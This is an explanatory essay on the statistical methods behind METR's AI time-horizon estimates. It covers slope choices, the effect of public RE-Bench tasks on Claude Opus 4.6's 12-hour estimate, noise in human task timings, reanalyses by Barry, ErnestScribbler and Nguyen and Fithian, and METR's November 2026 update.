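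The information formula for item response models can be used to estimate the cost of more precision. If the slope is known to be 0.6, a task at the AI model's horizon contributes 0.6² × 0.25 = 0.09 units of information about log h. A 95% interval that extends a factor of two either side of the estimate requires a standard error of ln 2/1.96 = 0.35, and therefore 8 units of information, or about 90 independent tasks. If the horizon is 12 hours and human time costs $100 an hour, one human attempt at each task would cost $108,000, and four attempts at each would cost $432,000. Running the AI model once on all 90 tasks would cost $9,000 at $100 a trial.

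### The same runs, analysed differently

In March 2026 METR published an analysis by Alexander Barry of how much its results depend on modelling choices. A mistake that METR had just corrected prompted the analysis. METR's fitting procedure had penalised steep slopes, which made the curves slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of recent models by up to about a quarter.

Shallow curves inflate the horizons of strong models because those models do well on most of the suite. Suppose a model succeeds on 82% of one-hour tasks, and the curve has to pass through that point. The curve reaches 50% at about 8 hours if its slope is 0.7, at 12 hours if its slope is 0.6, and at almost 20 hours if its slope is 0.5.

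Failures on trivial tasks can flatten the curve in the same way. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there pull the fit strongly toward a shallower slope. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled.

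Public tasks made an even bigger difference. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks. Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. This was mainly because of RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed, and made large gains on three others.

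Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, so leaked answers seem unlikely to explain the pattern. RE-Bench tasks involve optimising software or a training run, and Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at this in general. Barry concluded that the drop probably shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

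Several reasonable analyses of the same runs therefore give quite different horizons for Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 12.0 hours |
| One slope shared by all AI models | about 8.3 hours |
| Standard curve, corrected for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise in task lengths | 5.3 hours |

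All of these lie in the lower part of METR's interval. Barry considered the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis, but the table is still a reason to treat 12 hours as a high estimate.

### Why a shared slope predicts better

METR's standard method fits a separate slope for each AI model. Barry compared it with a version in which all models share one slope but keep their own horizons. Barry tested the alternatives by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting the curves to the rest and predicting the results on the missing family. The shared slope had the lowest error on both measures. Pulling the separate slopes towards their average also improved the predictions, and a stronger pull improved them more.

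This is a limited form of borrowing, in which earlier models' results help determine the shape of the curve and the new model's own results determine its position. Knowing the slope also makes short tasks more useful. With a slope of 0.6, a one-hour task provides 60% as much information about a 12-hour horizon as a 12-hour task does. Estimating the slope from the same few results would use up part of that information.

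The test left out task families, not AI models, so it doesn't show that the next frontier model will have the same slope. A model that was unusually reliable on short tasks but no better on long ones would have a steeper curve, and using the shared slope would misestimate its horizon. The test also provides no evidence about tasks longer than 30 hours.

### Uncertain human times

METR calculates its intervals as if the human time for each task were exact. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. If an expert estimates 16 hours, the true length could easily be 4 or 64 hours.

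When estimates of task length are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. This raises the horizons of the strongest models. When Barry capped every task at eight hours, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%.

Barry also used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which involves adding more random noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizon changes, and extrapolating back to estimate the horizon without noise. For Opus 4.6, adding about as much noise as the data already contained raised the 50% horizon by a factor of 1.57 on average. Dividing 12 hours by that factor gives the 7.6 hours in the table. But the effect ranged from no change to a 150% increase across simulations, so the correction is very uncertain.

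A later reanalysis found an error in the other direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post from 29 November, included failed human attempts, which METR's average leaves out. An attempt abandoned after ten hours is evidence that the task takes longer than the successful times suggest. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would offset much of Barry's correction.

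ErnestScribbler also included the uncertainty in human times in the final intervals, which made them only 14% wider. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The results differ because independent errors partly cancel. If 26 estimated lengths are each typically wrong by a factor of 2.9, their average is wrong by a factor of only about 1.2. If the same experts overestimate every task, their errors don't cancel, and adding more tasks doesn't reduce the overall error.

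### A flat stretch in the curve

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this in October with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced METR's straight line with a spline, a smooth curve, and used the same spline for every AI model. A more elaborate version, based on an item response model, also gave each task its own difficulty and allowed for similarities between tasks in the same family.

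The fitted curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian checked the new curves by splitting the families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. Both versions of the curves beat the shared-slope method on all 12 measures of prediction quality, and the shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11. Barry had already tried flexible curves without beating the shared slope, probably because each AI model had its own curve. The data seem to support one curve estimated from all 26 models better than 26 curves estimated separately.

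Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, a range where the suite has many tasks. Some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals, which account for random variation in the choice of tasks but not for a curve of the wrong shape. For the strongest models, whose horizons fall where the suite has few tasks, the new methods and the old one gave nearly the same curves.

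The reanalysis also measured how similar the repeated runs are. If all runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one AI model on one task should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. The item response version accounts for this by giving less weight to each additional run, whereas METR fits its curve as if the runs were independent and uses the bootstrap to account for their similarity.

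### Can the trend be right if the estimates are noisy?

In December 2025 Shashwat Goel argued in *How to game the METR plot* that there was very little evidence about the latest models. Their horizons were between one and four hours, and METR's data contained only 14 tasks in that range. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. A few months later, the effect of five RE-Bench tasks on Opus 4.6's estimated horizon showed that Goel was right to worry about individual estimates.

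A commenter replied that the case for exponential progress is based on a six-year trend and similar trends in other data, not on the few newest tasks. METR has made a similar point, as it found exponential growth in other domains, though with different time horizons.

The arithmetic supports this reply. The doubling time depends on how fast log h rises with release date. If all human times are too long by the same factor c, every log h is too high by log c, and the rate of increase stays the same. Consistent with this, ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, even though the horizons could be off by a factor of two.

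Errors that grow with task length do not cancel out. If METR's strongest human testers attempted the hardest tasks, the measured times for those tasks would be too short relative to the others, and the estimated horizons of recent models would be too low. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this. The choice of tasks also matters. In METR's January revision, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the tasks were the same. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that comparison reused the old estimates for the earliest models.

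There is therefore strong evidence of rapid growth over several years, but only weak evidence about the latest change in pace. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee noted that this might be a real acceleration or a statistical artefact. GPT-5.2's estimate of about 6 hours lies inside Opus 4.6's confidence interval. However, METR resamples the tasks separately for each model, and a paired comparison, which uses the same resampled tasks for both models, would be more precise.

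*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) goes further and argues that the data can't show which kind of growth curve is right. METR had found in 2025 that an exponential fitted better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But curves that are similar over the period covered by the data can diverge quickly afterwards, and the newest models, which would help most in telling the curves apart, have the widest confidence intervals.

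Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and METR doesn't model that variation. This is less convincing as a claim about average success on tasks of a given length. METR fits its curve to results on both easy and hard tasks, so the variation in difficulty already makes the curve shallower. Barry estimated Opus 4.6's 80% horizon using a local regression, which assumes no particular curve, and got a little over an hour, close to the standard estimate.

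### The November 2026 update

On 20 November METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes time horizons and a new index called MCI, which has its own statistical model. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some abilities continued to improve exponentially.

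METR also added tasks that depend on judgement, and AI models did less well on them. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon based on tasks that a program can score may therefore overstate how well models would do on open-ended work of the same length, no matter how many of these automatically scored tasks the suite contains.

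Longer tasks address the shortage that made horizons above 16 hours unreliable, but measuring how long they take people is again a problem. A task that takes a person several weeks is too expensive to time repeatedly, so its length will usually be an estimate. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may not keep rising with human time as it has so far, and the curve could have another flat stretch beyond 30 hours. METR could check for one by plotting the difficulty of the new tasks against their estimated lengths, if current models solve some of them and fail others.
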